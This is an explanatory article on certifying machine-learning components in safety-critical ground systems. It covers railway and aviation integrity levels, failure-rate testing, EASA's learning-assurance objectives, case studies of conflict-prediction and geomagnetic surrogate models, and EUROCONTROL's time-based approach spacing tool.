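# Assurance of machine-learning components in safety-critical ground systems

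## Why machine learning does not fit ordinary safety approval

Machine-learning components are system parts that get their behaviour from a model fitted to data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Developers are adding them to ground equipment whose failure can kill, such as the tools controllers use to keep aircraft apart, the cameras used to look for obstacles ahead of a train, and the software a car uses to recognise pedestrians. A regulator or an authorised body usually has to approve such equipment. The developer earns this approval through assurance, the planned work and evidence that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

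Safety approval standards developed around hand-written software, and they rely on properties that a trained model lacks. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) compared aviation standards for airborne and ground-based systems with a typical machine-learning development process and outlined what a new standard would need.

### How written software earns approval

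A railway signal, for example, must stay red while a train occupies the track beyond it. Engineers start with the hazard that the signal clears while the track is occupied, judge how bad the consequences would be, and set a limit on how often it may happen. They divide that limit among the parts of the system, commonly with a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that can combine to cause the hazard. Then they write requirements, first for the whole system and then for each part, until they have requirements precise enough to program, such as "output red while the sensor reports the track as occupied."

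A programmer writes the code, and the developer records which lines implement which requirement, a practice called traceability. Testers derive tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, meaning which statements and branches of the code those tests run. If a branch never runs even though the tests cover every requirement, either a test is missing or the code does something that nobody asked for. Engineers draw this process as a V. Requirements become more specific down the left side, and up the right side engineers combine the parts and check them at each stage.

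The procedure does not produce a failure rate for the software. Unlike a relay, which wears out at a rate its maker can measure, software does not wear out, and each of its failures comes from a mistake present from the start. Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that the aviation guidelines deliberately avoid software failure probabilities. Instead, they require developers to be more rigorous in finding and removing errors when the consequences of an error are worse.

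Integrity levels are the grades of that rigour. The railway scale runs from SIL 1 to SIL 4. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a SIL 4 function may fail dangerously between one in a billion and one in a hundred million times per hour, and each step down the scale allows ten times more. Engineers can calculate whether a hardware design meets such a rate. For software, the level mainly sets how demanding the development must be. Air traffic equipment on the ground has its own scale in the standard DO-278A, whose Assurance Level 1 applies to software with a potentially catastrophic effect on aircraft (Aerospace Industries Association, *Considering Security of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation*, 2024). The scale for cars is in the standard ISO 26262, which manufacturers adopt voluntarily, according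 to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies. The law approves the vehicle model and does not certify its separate pieces of equipment.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Its top claim might be that a signal never clears a train to enter occupied track. Smaller claims support it, each resting ultimately on a test report, an analysis or a review. On European railways, an independent assessor examines the system and its safety case before the authority considers an application for approval.

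### Where the chain breaks

A neural network that detects people on the track contains code, mostly multiplications and additions, which a developer can trace and test in the usual way. But much the same code would run if the network had been trained to read road signs. The network detects people because of its weights, a large file of numbers that a training program adjusted until the outputs matched a set of labelled examples. No single weight or line of code corresponds to the requirement "detect a person". *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) identifies this as the break between requirement and implementation, and quotes CoDANN II, an aviation report on neural networks: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic."

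It is easy to take the wrong lesson from that. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* goes on to treat the network's output as non-deterministic, and *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) relays an argument by the safety engineer Philip Koopman that machine learning breaks the V because it is probabilistic. Yet a network that has stopped learning is deterministic, as Pai explains. It gives the same answer to the same image every time, right or wrong, and in this it resembles any other program. Chance enters through the images that happen to arrive. Pai accordingly defines the probability of failure as

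P(failure) = Σ Pr(x) · e(x), summed over all possible inputs x,

where Pr(x) is how often the input x occurs and e(x) is 1 if the model gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The trouble is that nobody can work out e(x) for unseen images by reading the weights, whereas a reviewer can often do the equivalent for the signal program by reading its code.

Structural coverage applies even less well to neural networks. Most inputs to a network run the same instructions, rather than taking different branches as they would in hand-written software. A single photograph can therefore exercise practically all the code, and Delseny and colleagues conclude that such coverage gives little information about whether the network behaves correctly. Researchers have proposed substitutes since 2017, starting with neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that the tests push above some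 threshold. High neuron coverage turned out to be very easy to achieve. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), two test inputs were enough to reach 100% on a small network that reads handwritten digits.

Later coverage measures are harder to satisfy, but there is little evidence that they help find faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined seven of them on six model-dataset pairs with five test-set sizes, and concluded that coverage is a poor indicator of fault detection. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 89 papers in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* and found the evidence linking coverage to model quality generally discouraging. However, they report some studies in which one family of measures, which compares test inputs with the training data, rose with the number of errors found.

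A more basic defect of one leading measure is that adding tests can lower its score. The measure scores a test set by how widely the network's internal values spread. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two tests that drive a unit to +10 and −10 produce a variance of 100. Adding two more that drive it to +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger set checks everything the smaller one did. The measure's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test set twenty times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester cannot tell when to stop. These defects make it hard for an assessor to include the measure in an approval.

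The requirements are in difficulty too. Nobody can state in terms of pixels what a person looks like; if somebody could, a programmer could write the detector. Delseny and colleagues therefore count the dataset as part of the specification, which means that it has to be correct, complete and consistent like any other requirement. Their example is the word "pedestrian". A dictionary defines it as a person going on foot, and that leaves out people in wheelchairs. Writing "person" instead captures the intention but is so vague that it settles little. In practice the component's idea of a pedestrian depends on which figures the labellers marked, and the older standards contain no step for checking their work. (European aviation guidance adds such steps in a W-shaped process, with one V for designing and training the model and another for implementing and verifying it on its hardware.)

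A dataset can only represent conditions that someone thought to include. The operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions under which a component is meant to work. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite a simple ODD for a weld-inspection camera, which covers a range of brightness, rotation of up to 30 degrees either way, and displacement of up to 5 millimetres. The list for a street or a railway line is far longer and harder to complete. Pai would also have the ODD describe how often each condition occurs, Pr(x), because the probability of failure depends on it. For the same reason, AMLAS, a method for arguing the safety of machine-learning components, ties the argument to the surrounding system and its operating context, as *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) notes.

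### Failures per hour and errors per image

If traces and coverage can no longer support the safety argument, it has to rely more on measured performance. Developers usually report accuracy, the share of images or predictions that a model gets right. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare the typical figure of 80 to 99% with the SIL rates and find that it falls short. Their conclusion is probably right for SIL 4, but the comparison does not establish it, because the units differ. An accuracy of 99% means one error in a hundred images, while SIL 4 means less than one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours. To convert one to the other, an engineer has to know how many images arrive in an hour, how many of them matter, and whether a single wrong answer is enough to cause harm.

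A camera that takes thirty images a second takes 108,000 an hour, and a model that classifies them with 99% accuracy gets 1,080 wrong. Most of those errors may be harmless, since some occur on empty track and the next image may correct others.

Delseny and colleagues roughly convert a detector's accuracy into an hourly failure rate by counting obstacles instead of images. In a city, with one obstacle to recognise every minute, a detector that misses one obstacle in a thousand would miss 0.06 per hour, or about one every 17 hours. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, it would miss 0.001 per hour. The failure rates differ by a factor of sixty, although the component and its accuracy are the same.

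Pai gives a fuller conversion. It concerns a system on board an aircraft, but the method would carry over to a train or a car. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for "No Entry" signs so that the system can warn the crew. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The software considers twelve images and confirms a sign if the network has found it in at least six, so it fails when seven or more images are misses. If each image is an independent trial with probability p of a miss, then

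P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. The target is just met at p = 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. At that value the formula gives about one failure in 20,000 operations. A network that is wrong on every tenth image can thus, on paper, belong to a system that is right 99.995% of the time.

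The calculation assumes that errors in different images are independent, but successive video frames show almost the same scene, and glare that hides the sign in one frame probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, where all twelve images succeed or fail together, the system misses one sign in ten, which is two thousand times the calculated rate, even though the network's score per image is unchanged. Pai concedes that the frames are not independent. He keeps the assumption for setting the requirements, but insists that developers verify those requirements on data in which the frames do depend on one another. This approach is reasonable, but it means that developers have to test whole sequences to find out whether the system meets its target per operation, because a good score per image is not enough to show that.

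### What testing without failure can support

A developer could avoid the conversion altogether by running the complete system and counting its failures. Suppose that it fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials in a row without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the tester needs a run so long that a system with rate p would get through it clean at most 5% of the time:

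(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula to size tests of software that estimates shoppers' ages. For p = 1%, it gives 299 trials. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so as a rule of thumb, n trials without failure support a failure rate of about 3/n. For a rate per hour, n counts hours instead of trials. Supporting a rate of one failure in 100 million hours, the looser end of SIL 4, therefore takes about 300 million hours without a failure.

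| Level | Tolerable dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours to support the looser limit (95% confidence) | The same in years of continuous running |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 |

Ten thousand units running day and night would need almost three and a half years to complete the SIL 4 test. A single failure would raise the required total to about 474 million hours.

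Nobody tests signalling software for 34,000 years, so confidence in SIL 4 software comes mostly from the requirements, traces, reviews and coverage. Using a trained component weakens that evidence, and testing cannot make up for the loss at the highest integrity levels. Learning theory has not made up for it either. Delseny and colleagues apply a classical bound on how far a model's error in service can exceed its error in training. They calculate that limiting the difference to one in a hundred thousand for a deep network would require around 10¹⁵ training examples, but add that research is producing tighter bounds.

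Even the figure of 300 million hours assumes that the trials are independent and equally likely to fail, that the conditions and the software stay the same, and that the tester notices every failure. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues treat their own numbers as a rule of thumb, because some faces are harder to judge than others. Hours on one commuter line in good weather resemble each other, so the thousandth adds less evidence than the first. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that a clean record may reflect tests that tend to succeed together, or a faulty check that misses real failures, and that further clean runs may add no confidence unless an assessor has other evidence against such explanations. However, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes starting beliefs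 from which an assessor who doubts independence ends up almost as confident as one who assumes it. The confidence gained from testing therefore depends heavily on what the assessor could already rule out before the tests began.

Prior confidence can also shorten the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a calculation for self-driving vehicles in which an assessor who already has fairly high confidence in the failure rate might need only a feasible amount of driving. For written software, that prior confidence can come from the development process, but for a trained component the value of that process is in dispute. Frequent updates add to the problem because a retrained network is a different component, and on a strict view its count of failure-free hours restarts at zero.

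### Three kinds of failure

A test record, however long, is evidence only that a component met the requirement the testers checked, under the conditions in which they checked it. A trained component can also cause harm that the requirement does not cover, and in conditions the testers did not try.

The simplest case is a model that does not meet its requirement. For example, the specification requires the network to detect a person at a certain distance, but the network fails to detect someone standing there in ordinary daylight. The model did not generalise well enough, meaning that it performed too poorly on unseen data from the intended conditions. Test sets measure generalisation, and more data or a better model may fix the problem.

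A component can also meet its requirement when the requirement itself is wrong. If the people who compile the data for a pedestrian detector leave out wheelchair users, wheelchair users will probably be missing from both the training set and the test set, so measured accuracy stays high and no test fails. While revising ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, the car industry encountered the general problem that equipment can endanger people through the limits of its intended function even when no part of it has failed. This led to a companion standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which directs developers to search for unsafe situations that they do not yet know about. More testing against the same dataset will not find these situations, but a hazard analysis, a reviewer from outside the team or an accident might.

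A model can also fail after meeting a sound requirement because conditions have changed. Suppose a detector misses 20% of obstacles in fog and 0.1% in clear air. If fog accounts for 1% of encounters, it misses about 0.3% overall. In a valley where fog accounts for 10%, the same detector misses about 2.1%, seven times as many. Engineers call a lasting shift like this data drift. A runtime monitor is a separate mechanism that watches the component and triggers a safe fallback. It can help catch inputs unlike those in training, though Delseny and colleagues warned in 2021 that the reliability of such monitors was not guaranteed. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues consider drift detectable and worry more about what follows, since retraining the model may mean revising the ODD as well, which is slow and expensive.

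People can disagree about which of these failures has occurred. When a detector misses somebody in fog, the developer may say that the ODD excluded fog and that the operator should not have run the system. The operator may answer that fog is normal on that line and that the ODD should have included it. The outcome determines whether action is required from whoever trains the model, whoever wrote the requirement, or the operator, who should have noticed the fog.

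## The European aviation guidance and two attempts to satisfy it

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to settle questions like the one about fog before equipment enters service. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, lists what a developer should show about a component's data, training and operating conditions. The list applies to air traffic equipment on the ground as well as to aircraft. EASA calls the steps for showing this learning assurance. They are meant to give confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component will generalise well enough.

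Researchers have applied the guidance to a neural network that imitates a model of the Earth's magnetic field, and to a tool that predicts when two aircraft will come too close together. The magnetic-field project needed a lot of computing power and ran into gaps in the theory. The aircraft tool scored very well overall, but its errors grew as the aircraft approached each other.

### Two grades for each component

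EASA grades a system from Level 0 to Level 3 by how much it takes over from the person using it (EASA, 2026). A Level 0 system collects or analyses information without dealing directly with a user or influencing a decision. A Level 1 system assists a person, who takes every decision and carries out every action. A Level 2 system can choose and carry out actions itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. A Level 3 system acts with little or no human intervention. A tool that warns a controller of a conflict would be at Level 1, or at Level 2 if it could also send one of the aircraft a new heading. Issue 02 covers Levels 1 and 2 and divides each into A and B.

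EASA also uses the assurance level, which depends on how much harm a failure could do, because the AI level does not measure danger. A display that makes no decisions could still cause a collision if a controller relies heavily on it and one number is wrong. The usual scale for air traffic software runs from SWAL 1, the most demanding, to SWAL 4. EASA's tables show this scale beside the DO-278A levels and the scale for airborne equipment.

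Issue 02 contains 46 numbered objectives on requirements, data, learning and implementation, and more on areas such as human factors and security. How many a developer has to satisfy depends on both the assurance level and the AI level. At each assurance level, an objective is either compulsory or left to the developer's discretion, and some compulsory objectives require an independent check. Each objective also applies only from a certain AI level upward (1A, 1B, 2A or 2B), so more objectives apply to a tool when it moves from advising a controller to acting under supervision. The same objective can also be stricter for a more critical component. For example, EASA might tolerate some overlap between training and test data in a low-criticality application, but not in a critical one.

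EASA will also not initially accept a machine-learning component that contains SWAL 1 or SWAL 2 items, because it has little operating experience with them and some of the hardest objectives have no agreed means of compliance at those levels. If the component learned from unlabelled data, the highest level EASA will accept is SWAL 4. These limits are stricter than those for airborne equipment, where EASA accepts level C, which its table puts in the same column as SWAL 2. The guidance therefore does not yet offer a route to approval for the most critical ground functions, where testing alone cannot supply enough evidence.

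### The W-shaped process, step by step

The W, like the ordinary V, begins with requirements. For a conflict-prediction tool, the developer would first describe the conditions in which the whole system will operate, such as the airspace, the altitudes and the density of traffic. Under objective DA-03, the developer then defines the component's own ODD, which adds conditions that matter only to the model, perhaps the accuracy of the position reports. The ODD can be narrower than the system's operating conditions, so that the model is used only where it performs well enough. Under DA-07, specialists review the list of conditions and their ranges. They may still overlook a condition such as fog, but anyone can check later whether it was on the list.

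The developer also writes requirements for the data (DA-04), covering their origin, accuracy, labelling and how completely they represent the ODD. During data management, the developer collects data to those requirements (DM-01), checks the labels (DM-02) and divides the data into training, validation and test sets (DM-06). The developer fits the model on the training set, uses the validation set to choose between versions, and keeps the test set for the final evaluation. If a poor test result leads the developer to change the data or the training, the test set may no longer count as unseen, and the developer may have to collect a new one.

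Before training begins, the developer records the type of model, the training method and the model's expected performance (LM-02). The developer must also confirm that the model will not keep learning in service, since EASA does not accept such systems at this stage. Objective LM-04, which is hard to meet, reads, "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." A generalisation bound is a limit, with a stated probability, on how much worse the model can perform in operation than it did in development.

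After training, the developer measures performance on the test set (LM-09) and checks that the output stays stable under small disturbances such as sensor noise (LM-12). The developer then tests the model in adverse conditions, including inputs from outside the ODD and inputs designed to mislead the model (LM-13). Under LM-16, the developer "should confirm that the trained model verification activities are complete", and EASA expects the performance evaluation to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. An ODD with ten parameters, each divided into five ranges, has 5¹⁰ combinations, almost ten million. But ten parameters form only 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of ranges, for a total of 1,125, and a single test covers 45 of these. Testing every pair is therefore practical, although it can miss a failure that occurs only when three unusual conditions coincide.

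The second V of the W covers the computer the model will run on. Engineers convert the trained model into a program for that computer, often with simpler arithmetic, and rounding can change a borderline answer. They have to show that the conversion preserved the model's properties (IMP-06), repeat the evaluation on the test set (IMP-08), and test the component once it is integrated on its hardware and connected to the rest of its subsystem (IMP-11).

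The developer can finish checking the data only after this verification on the target computer. Under objective DM-08, the developer confirms "the appropriateness of the defined ODD and of the data sets", and must check again whether the team identified the right inputs and whether the test set covers the whole ODD. If testing has shown that the ODD omitted something, the team can formally correct it at this stage.

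If some objectives are only partly met, EASA allows an extra layer of protection (SRM-01 and SRM-02), such as a runtime monitor that hands over to a conventional backup system. This layer can make up for gaps in learning assurance and in explaining the model's outputs, but it cannot replace the safety assessment. After approval, the organisation must keep collecting operational data and look for signs that safety margins are shrinking.

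### What is binding and what is still a draft

These objectives are not law. EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and warns that following it does not guarantee approval. EASA can still apply the objectives to an individual project, for instance through a Certification Review Item, a document that addresses a particular point of an application. The Concept Paper's annex applies parts of the guidance to several trial cases, including a tool for spacing aircraft on final approach.

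EASA began turning the guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Under EASA's terms of reference, the rulemaking builds on Issue 02, starting with a general framework and then adapting the rules to each aviation domain. Makers of air traffic equipment need that adaptation because they work under different rules from makers of aircraft. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In September 2026, EASA was still "moving toward domain-specific requirements", according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026).

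On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and invited comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and logic). It is a consultation draft of non-binding guidance, so it has the weakest standing of these documents.

The AI Act applies to aviation indirectly. Its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems enter through EASA's rules. The Council of the EU gave final approval to an amendment of the Act in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). For a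 maker of air traffic equipment, however, the most important date is when EASA's own rules take effect, and EASA has not finished writing them.

EASA also expects industry standards to help show developers which methods will satisfy an objective. The main candidate is ED-324, which the American body SAE International will publish as ARP6983. SAE and the European standards body EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 and were aiming to publish in June 2026, according to their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE released a draft for comment in August 2025, in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The standard has not been published, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026.

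ED-324 will cover the development and assurance of aeronautical systems and equipment that use machine learning, and the group's remit includes ground systems. EUROCAE (2026) calls ED-324 the first international standard of industrial best practice in this field. The group plans one report on reinforcement learning and another on use cases for June 2027, after the standard itself is due.

### A simple function that is still hard to assure

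*On the Feasibility of EASA Learning Assurance Objectives for Machine Learning Components* examines whether a developer could meet the objectives on a deliberately easy task. The component is a neural network that reproduces the International Geomagnetic Reference Field, a standard mathematical model of the Earth's magnetic field. Such a network is called a surrogate because it stands in for an existing calculation. Developers of a surrogate can compute the right answer for any input, so they need no human labellers and can generate as much data as is practical. EASA also lets them test a surrogate entirely on data from the original model, whereas it prefers real data for testing other components.

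The study still found ambiguous definitions, prohibitive computing requirements and very limited theoretical guarantees. It calls EASA's effort to structure the field valuable, but advises caution about such general recommendations.

The text of Issue 02 shows how each of these problems can arise. One of the bounds that EASA suggests for LM-04 limits the gap G between the error in training and the error in operation. With probability 1 − δ,

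G < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of training examples and d measures how flexible the family of models is. For a modest d of 10,000, a million examples and 95% confidence, the formula gives 0.23. A classifier that was wrong 1% of the time in training could then be wrong up to 24% of the time in operation without breaking the bound. Reducing the gap to one percentage point would take about 1.2 billion examples.

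Because such bounds demand so much data, EASA also allows ones that come from testing and do not depend on the model's flexibility. A standard result of this kind, Hoeffding's inequality, says that n independent test examples are enough to limit the gap to ε if

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, n is about 15,000, which many developers could manage. With ε = 0.00001, it is about 15 billion. A developer can therefore meet LM-04 fairly easily when a gap of one percentage point is acceptable, but can hardly meet it when the safety case depends on very rare errors. Under LM-14, the developer should also verify the bound on the test set, but this adds nothing if the bound came from that same test set.

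Most of the computing time goes into retraining. EASA wants developers to estimate how much the model would change if they trained it on different data (LM-07), and to study the effects of labelling errors, random starting values and training settings (LM-11). Each variation means training the model again. Training on every combination of ten versions of the data, five sets of starting values and five training settings takes 250 runs, or 2,500 hours if each run takes ten hours.

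Issue 02 is ambiguous in two places. First, it uses "variance" in two senses. In LM-07 the term has its usual statistical meaning, how much a model varies from one training set to another. For LM-08, EASA measures it as the variance of a single model's errors on its own training data. A model can have a small variance in the second sense and still change a great deal after retraining. Second, EASA defines representative data as data sampled "uniformly (according to the right distribution)". If fog occurs 1% of the time, a uniform sample would contain far more fog than a sample from the true distribution. Two assessors could read the definition differently, and the choice affects both what the model learns and what its test score means.

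The study suggests that the difficulty comes partly from the objectives, because its task avoids most of the problems that developers usually have with data. However, it covers only one function and one kind of network, so it cannot show that the objectives are generally unachievable.

### Predicting conflicts above Zurich

Pérez-Castán, Pérez Sanz and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Assurance Analysis for Further Certification Process of Machine Learning Techniques*, developed a tool much closer to air traffic equipment, which warns controllers when two aircraft are likely to pass too close to each other. They followed an earlier issue of EASA's guidance, which already contained the W-shaped process. In the airspace they studied, aircraft must stay 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The tool looks for "situations of interest", in which a pair will come within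 10 nautical miles and 1,000 feet.

The data came from position reports that aircraft broadcast over 15 days in June 2019 in one high-altitude sector of Zurich's airspace. Real losses of separation are rare because controllers prevent them, so the researchers shifted the times of flights to make aircraft that had crossed the sector at different times appear to be there together. Even then, the data contained few losses of separation. The final dataset had 60,469 pairs of aircraft and 2,841,803 samples, each describing one pair at one moment. About 5% of the samples were situations of interest. The researchers used 63% of the data for training, 27% for validation and 10% for testing.

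They compared 15 algorithms for classifying the situations and 17 for predicting the minimum distance, and chose gradient-boosted trees for both tasks. This method adds the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the ones before it. The classifier was 99% accurate and found 99% of the situations of interest. A program that always answered "no" would be 95% accurate on these data but find none of them. The distance predictions had a root-mean-square error of 3.3 nautical miles, about two-thirds of the required separation.

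To reduce false alarms, the researchers proposed alerting the controller only when both models agreed. They report that 99.9% of these combined predictions match reality and conclude that missed and false alerts together fall to 0.1%. But this conflicts with their finding that the combined rule misses 16% of the situations of interest. In 100,000 samples there would be about 5,000 such situations, and the tool would miss 800 of them, or 0.8% of all samples. The 99.9% may describe only the alerts that the tool gives. Pérez-Castán and colleagues add that 4.5% of the missed situations were actual conflicts, or 36 of the 800. For a safety tool, it might be better to alert when either model predicts a situation of interest, though it would cause more false alarms.

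The study also shows how a developer can follow the steps without obtaining all the evidence that Issue 02 now describes. The team reported that performance on the test set stayed within 8% of the earlier results, which is a useful measurement of generalisation but not a bound with a stated probability. For abnormal inputs, they set statistical limits and decided the tool should disregard samples outside them, whereas under LM-13 developers should test what the model does with such inputs. They also describe distributing samples at random between training and validation. The average pair supplied 47 samples, so unless the team kept each pair together, moments from the same encounter probably ended up in both sets. EASA's criterion for independent test data is that they share no data point with the other sets. This would not rule out the problem, because two moments a few seconds apart are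 different data points with almost the same content.

The most interesting result, which came from a question outside the process, was that predictions got worse as two aircraft neared their closest approach. The researchers had expected them to improve, since less could change in the time remaining. They grouped the errors by time to closest approach, in steps of 15 seconds. The root-mean-square error grew as that time shrank, and in the last group the share of unusually large errors rose above 7%. For one pair of aircraft, the error jumped by as much as 8 nautical miles between consecutive predictions. The classifier changed its output at least once for 20.6% of pairs, so a controller might see a warning appear, vanish and come back.

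Part of this deterioration may reflect which aircraft were in the last group. It was almost twice as large as the one before because it included pairs that were already flying apart when they entered the sector, and so were closest at the moment of entry. Many of these pairs were probably in no danger, and predicting 30 nautical miles when the true distance is 50 does no harm. Pérez-Castán and colleagues suggest filtering such pairs out, and admit that they have no clear explanation for the trend. The study therefore does not establish that the tool is at its worst when a collision threatens, but it does show that a single average error can hide large differences over time that a controller would need to know about.

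Pérez-Castán and colleagues conclude that the W-shaped process lacks an analysis of how errors depend on the time of prediction. They are right that no step requires one, but they also skipped the steps where time would normally be considered. Because their tool was at the earliest stage of research, they began with data management and set no specific requirements for the data. With an operational requirement such as "warn the controller at least two minutes before closest approach", they would have had to test at different times. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, in *HUCAN*, a research project on certifying automation for air traffic, warn that developers who set such requirements late may have to redesign the system.

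The pairwise coverage in LM-16 would reveal the problem only if the ODD included time to closest approach as a parameter. That is not an obvious choice, since nobody knows the exact time until the aircraft have passed each other. The ODD can therefore omit it for the same reason that it can omit fog.

### Methods for completeness, generalisation and robustness

EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) to find workable methods for some of the hardest objectives. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years on it with EU research funding, according to EASA. They worked on data completeness, generalisation and robustness (how well a model withstands disturbances and adverse conditions).

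Issue 02 reports their finding that no single measure of completeness is enough, and that developers must judge each case separately, using several methods and usually a great deal of expert work. In one simple method that EASA gives as an example, the developer divides each operating parameter into ranges, so that the possible inputs form a grid of boxes, and then counts the data points in each box.

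This quickly becomes impractical with the Zurich data. Each aircraft has a longitude, latitude, altitude, ground speed, vertical rate and heading, so a pair has twelve values. Dividing each value into only five ranges gives 5¹², or about 244 million, boxes. Even if all 2.8 million samples fell into different boxes, they would fill just over 1% of the grid. Many of the empty boxes describe situations that cannot occur or do not matter, but experts would have to judge which ones, and counting boxes was supposed to reduce the need for expert judgement.

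MLEAP examined methods that avoid filling such a grid. Principal component analysis compresses many parameters into two or three and plots the data, so that a person can look for gaps and dense clusters. A gap may mean that data is missing, or it may be natural, since aircraft keep to certain altitudes and often follow the same routes. Another method, suited to data with few dimensions, traces combinations of features through the dataset and shows which patterns account for 25%, 50% or 75% of it. For images and other complex data, the project considered entropy, a measure of how varied or complex the samples are, which can help identify regions that need more examples.

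Another method compares individual samples between two datasets to check whether the test set represents the same conditions as the training set. Such a comparison might also have shown whether one set in the Zurich study contained near-copies of samples in another. None of these methods can find a condition that nobody has recorded. EASA notes, for example, that data for language applications should reflect the diversity of users' accents. A dataset for transcribing radio calls could be large and evenly spread but still lack the accents of pilots from some regions, and an analyst who did not label accents might never notice.

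Issue 02 offers less on generalisation and robustness, and leaves the refinement of its methods to MLEAP's results. For robustness, EASA considers formal methods promising. These can prove mathematically that, for a given input, no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer. A search tool can also look for a small change that does alter it, and the developer can then add that case to the training data. EASA observes that, in the current state of research, formal methods seem to work only locally. A proof about one traffic situation covers slight variations of it, such as a small error in a reported position, but not a different pair of aircraft on different headings.

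## Spacing aircraft on final approach

A developer who cannot show that a model works throughout its ODD can use it only where the evidence is good, and must use something simpler elsewhere. EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation that supports air traffic management across Europe, designed its Calibration of Optimised Approach Spacing Tool (COAST) on this principle. COAST trains models on an airport's own traffic and weather records, and the models help set the gaps between landing aircraft that approach controllers see on their screens. *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance*, by De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues, describes the method and applies it to two other tasks. COAST is the spacing tool among EASA's trial cases in Issue 02.

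### Time instead of distance

An aircraft leaves rotating air behind it, called wake turbulence, which can upset another aircraft that follows too closely. Controllers have traditionally guarded against this with minimum distances that depend on the two aircraft. But a wake drifts away and weakens with time, and an aircraft flying into a headwind takes longer to cover the same distance over the ground. *Stepping stones towards a safe AI in aviation* (Llobet Lopez, 2021) gives an example in which 5 nautical miles take 122 seconds in a light headwind and 141 seconds in a strong one. If every pair flew 5 nautical miles apart, the runway would receive 29.5 aircraft an hour in the light wind and 25.5 in the strong one.

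Time-based separation keeps the time constant and lets the distance shrink. In the strong wind, 122 seconds corresponds to about 4.3 nautical miles by simple proportion, though Llobet Lopez's slide shows 4.6. Controllers cannot work this out for every pair, so a tool draws two marks behind each aircraft. The final target distance (FTD) is the separation the follower must still have when the leader reaches the runway. The initial target distance (ITD) is larger, because the gap closes as the leader slows to land. Cappellazzo's *Runway Throughput Enhancement Solutions* shows an Airbus A340 that has slowed to 135 knots while the A319 behind it is still flying at 160. At those speeds, the gap shrinks by about 0.4 nautical miles a minute.

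An FTD that is too short can put the follower into the leader's wake, bring it to the runway before the leader has left, or contribute to a mid-air collision. EASA lists these three hazards and summarises the safety strategy as "as safe as before". Each of the nine safety criteria requires the probability per approach of an unwanted event to be no higher than under the distance rules. Developers can therefore compare the new spacing with recorded landings instead of demonstrating an absolute failure rate through millions of failure-free hours. However, any risk already present under the distance rules becomes part of the standard.

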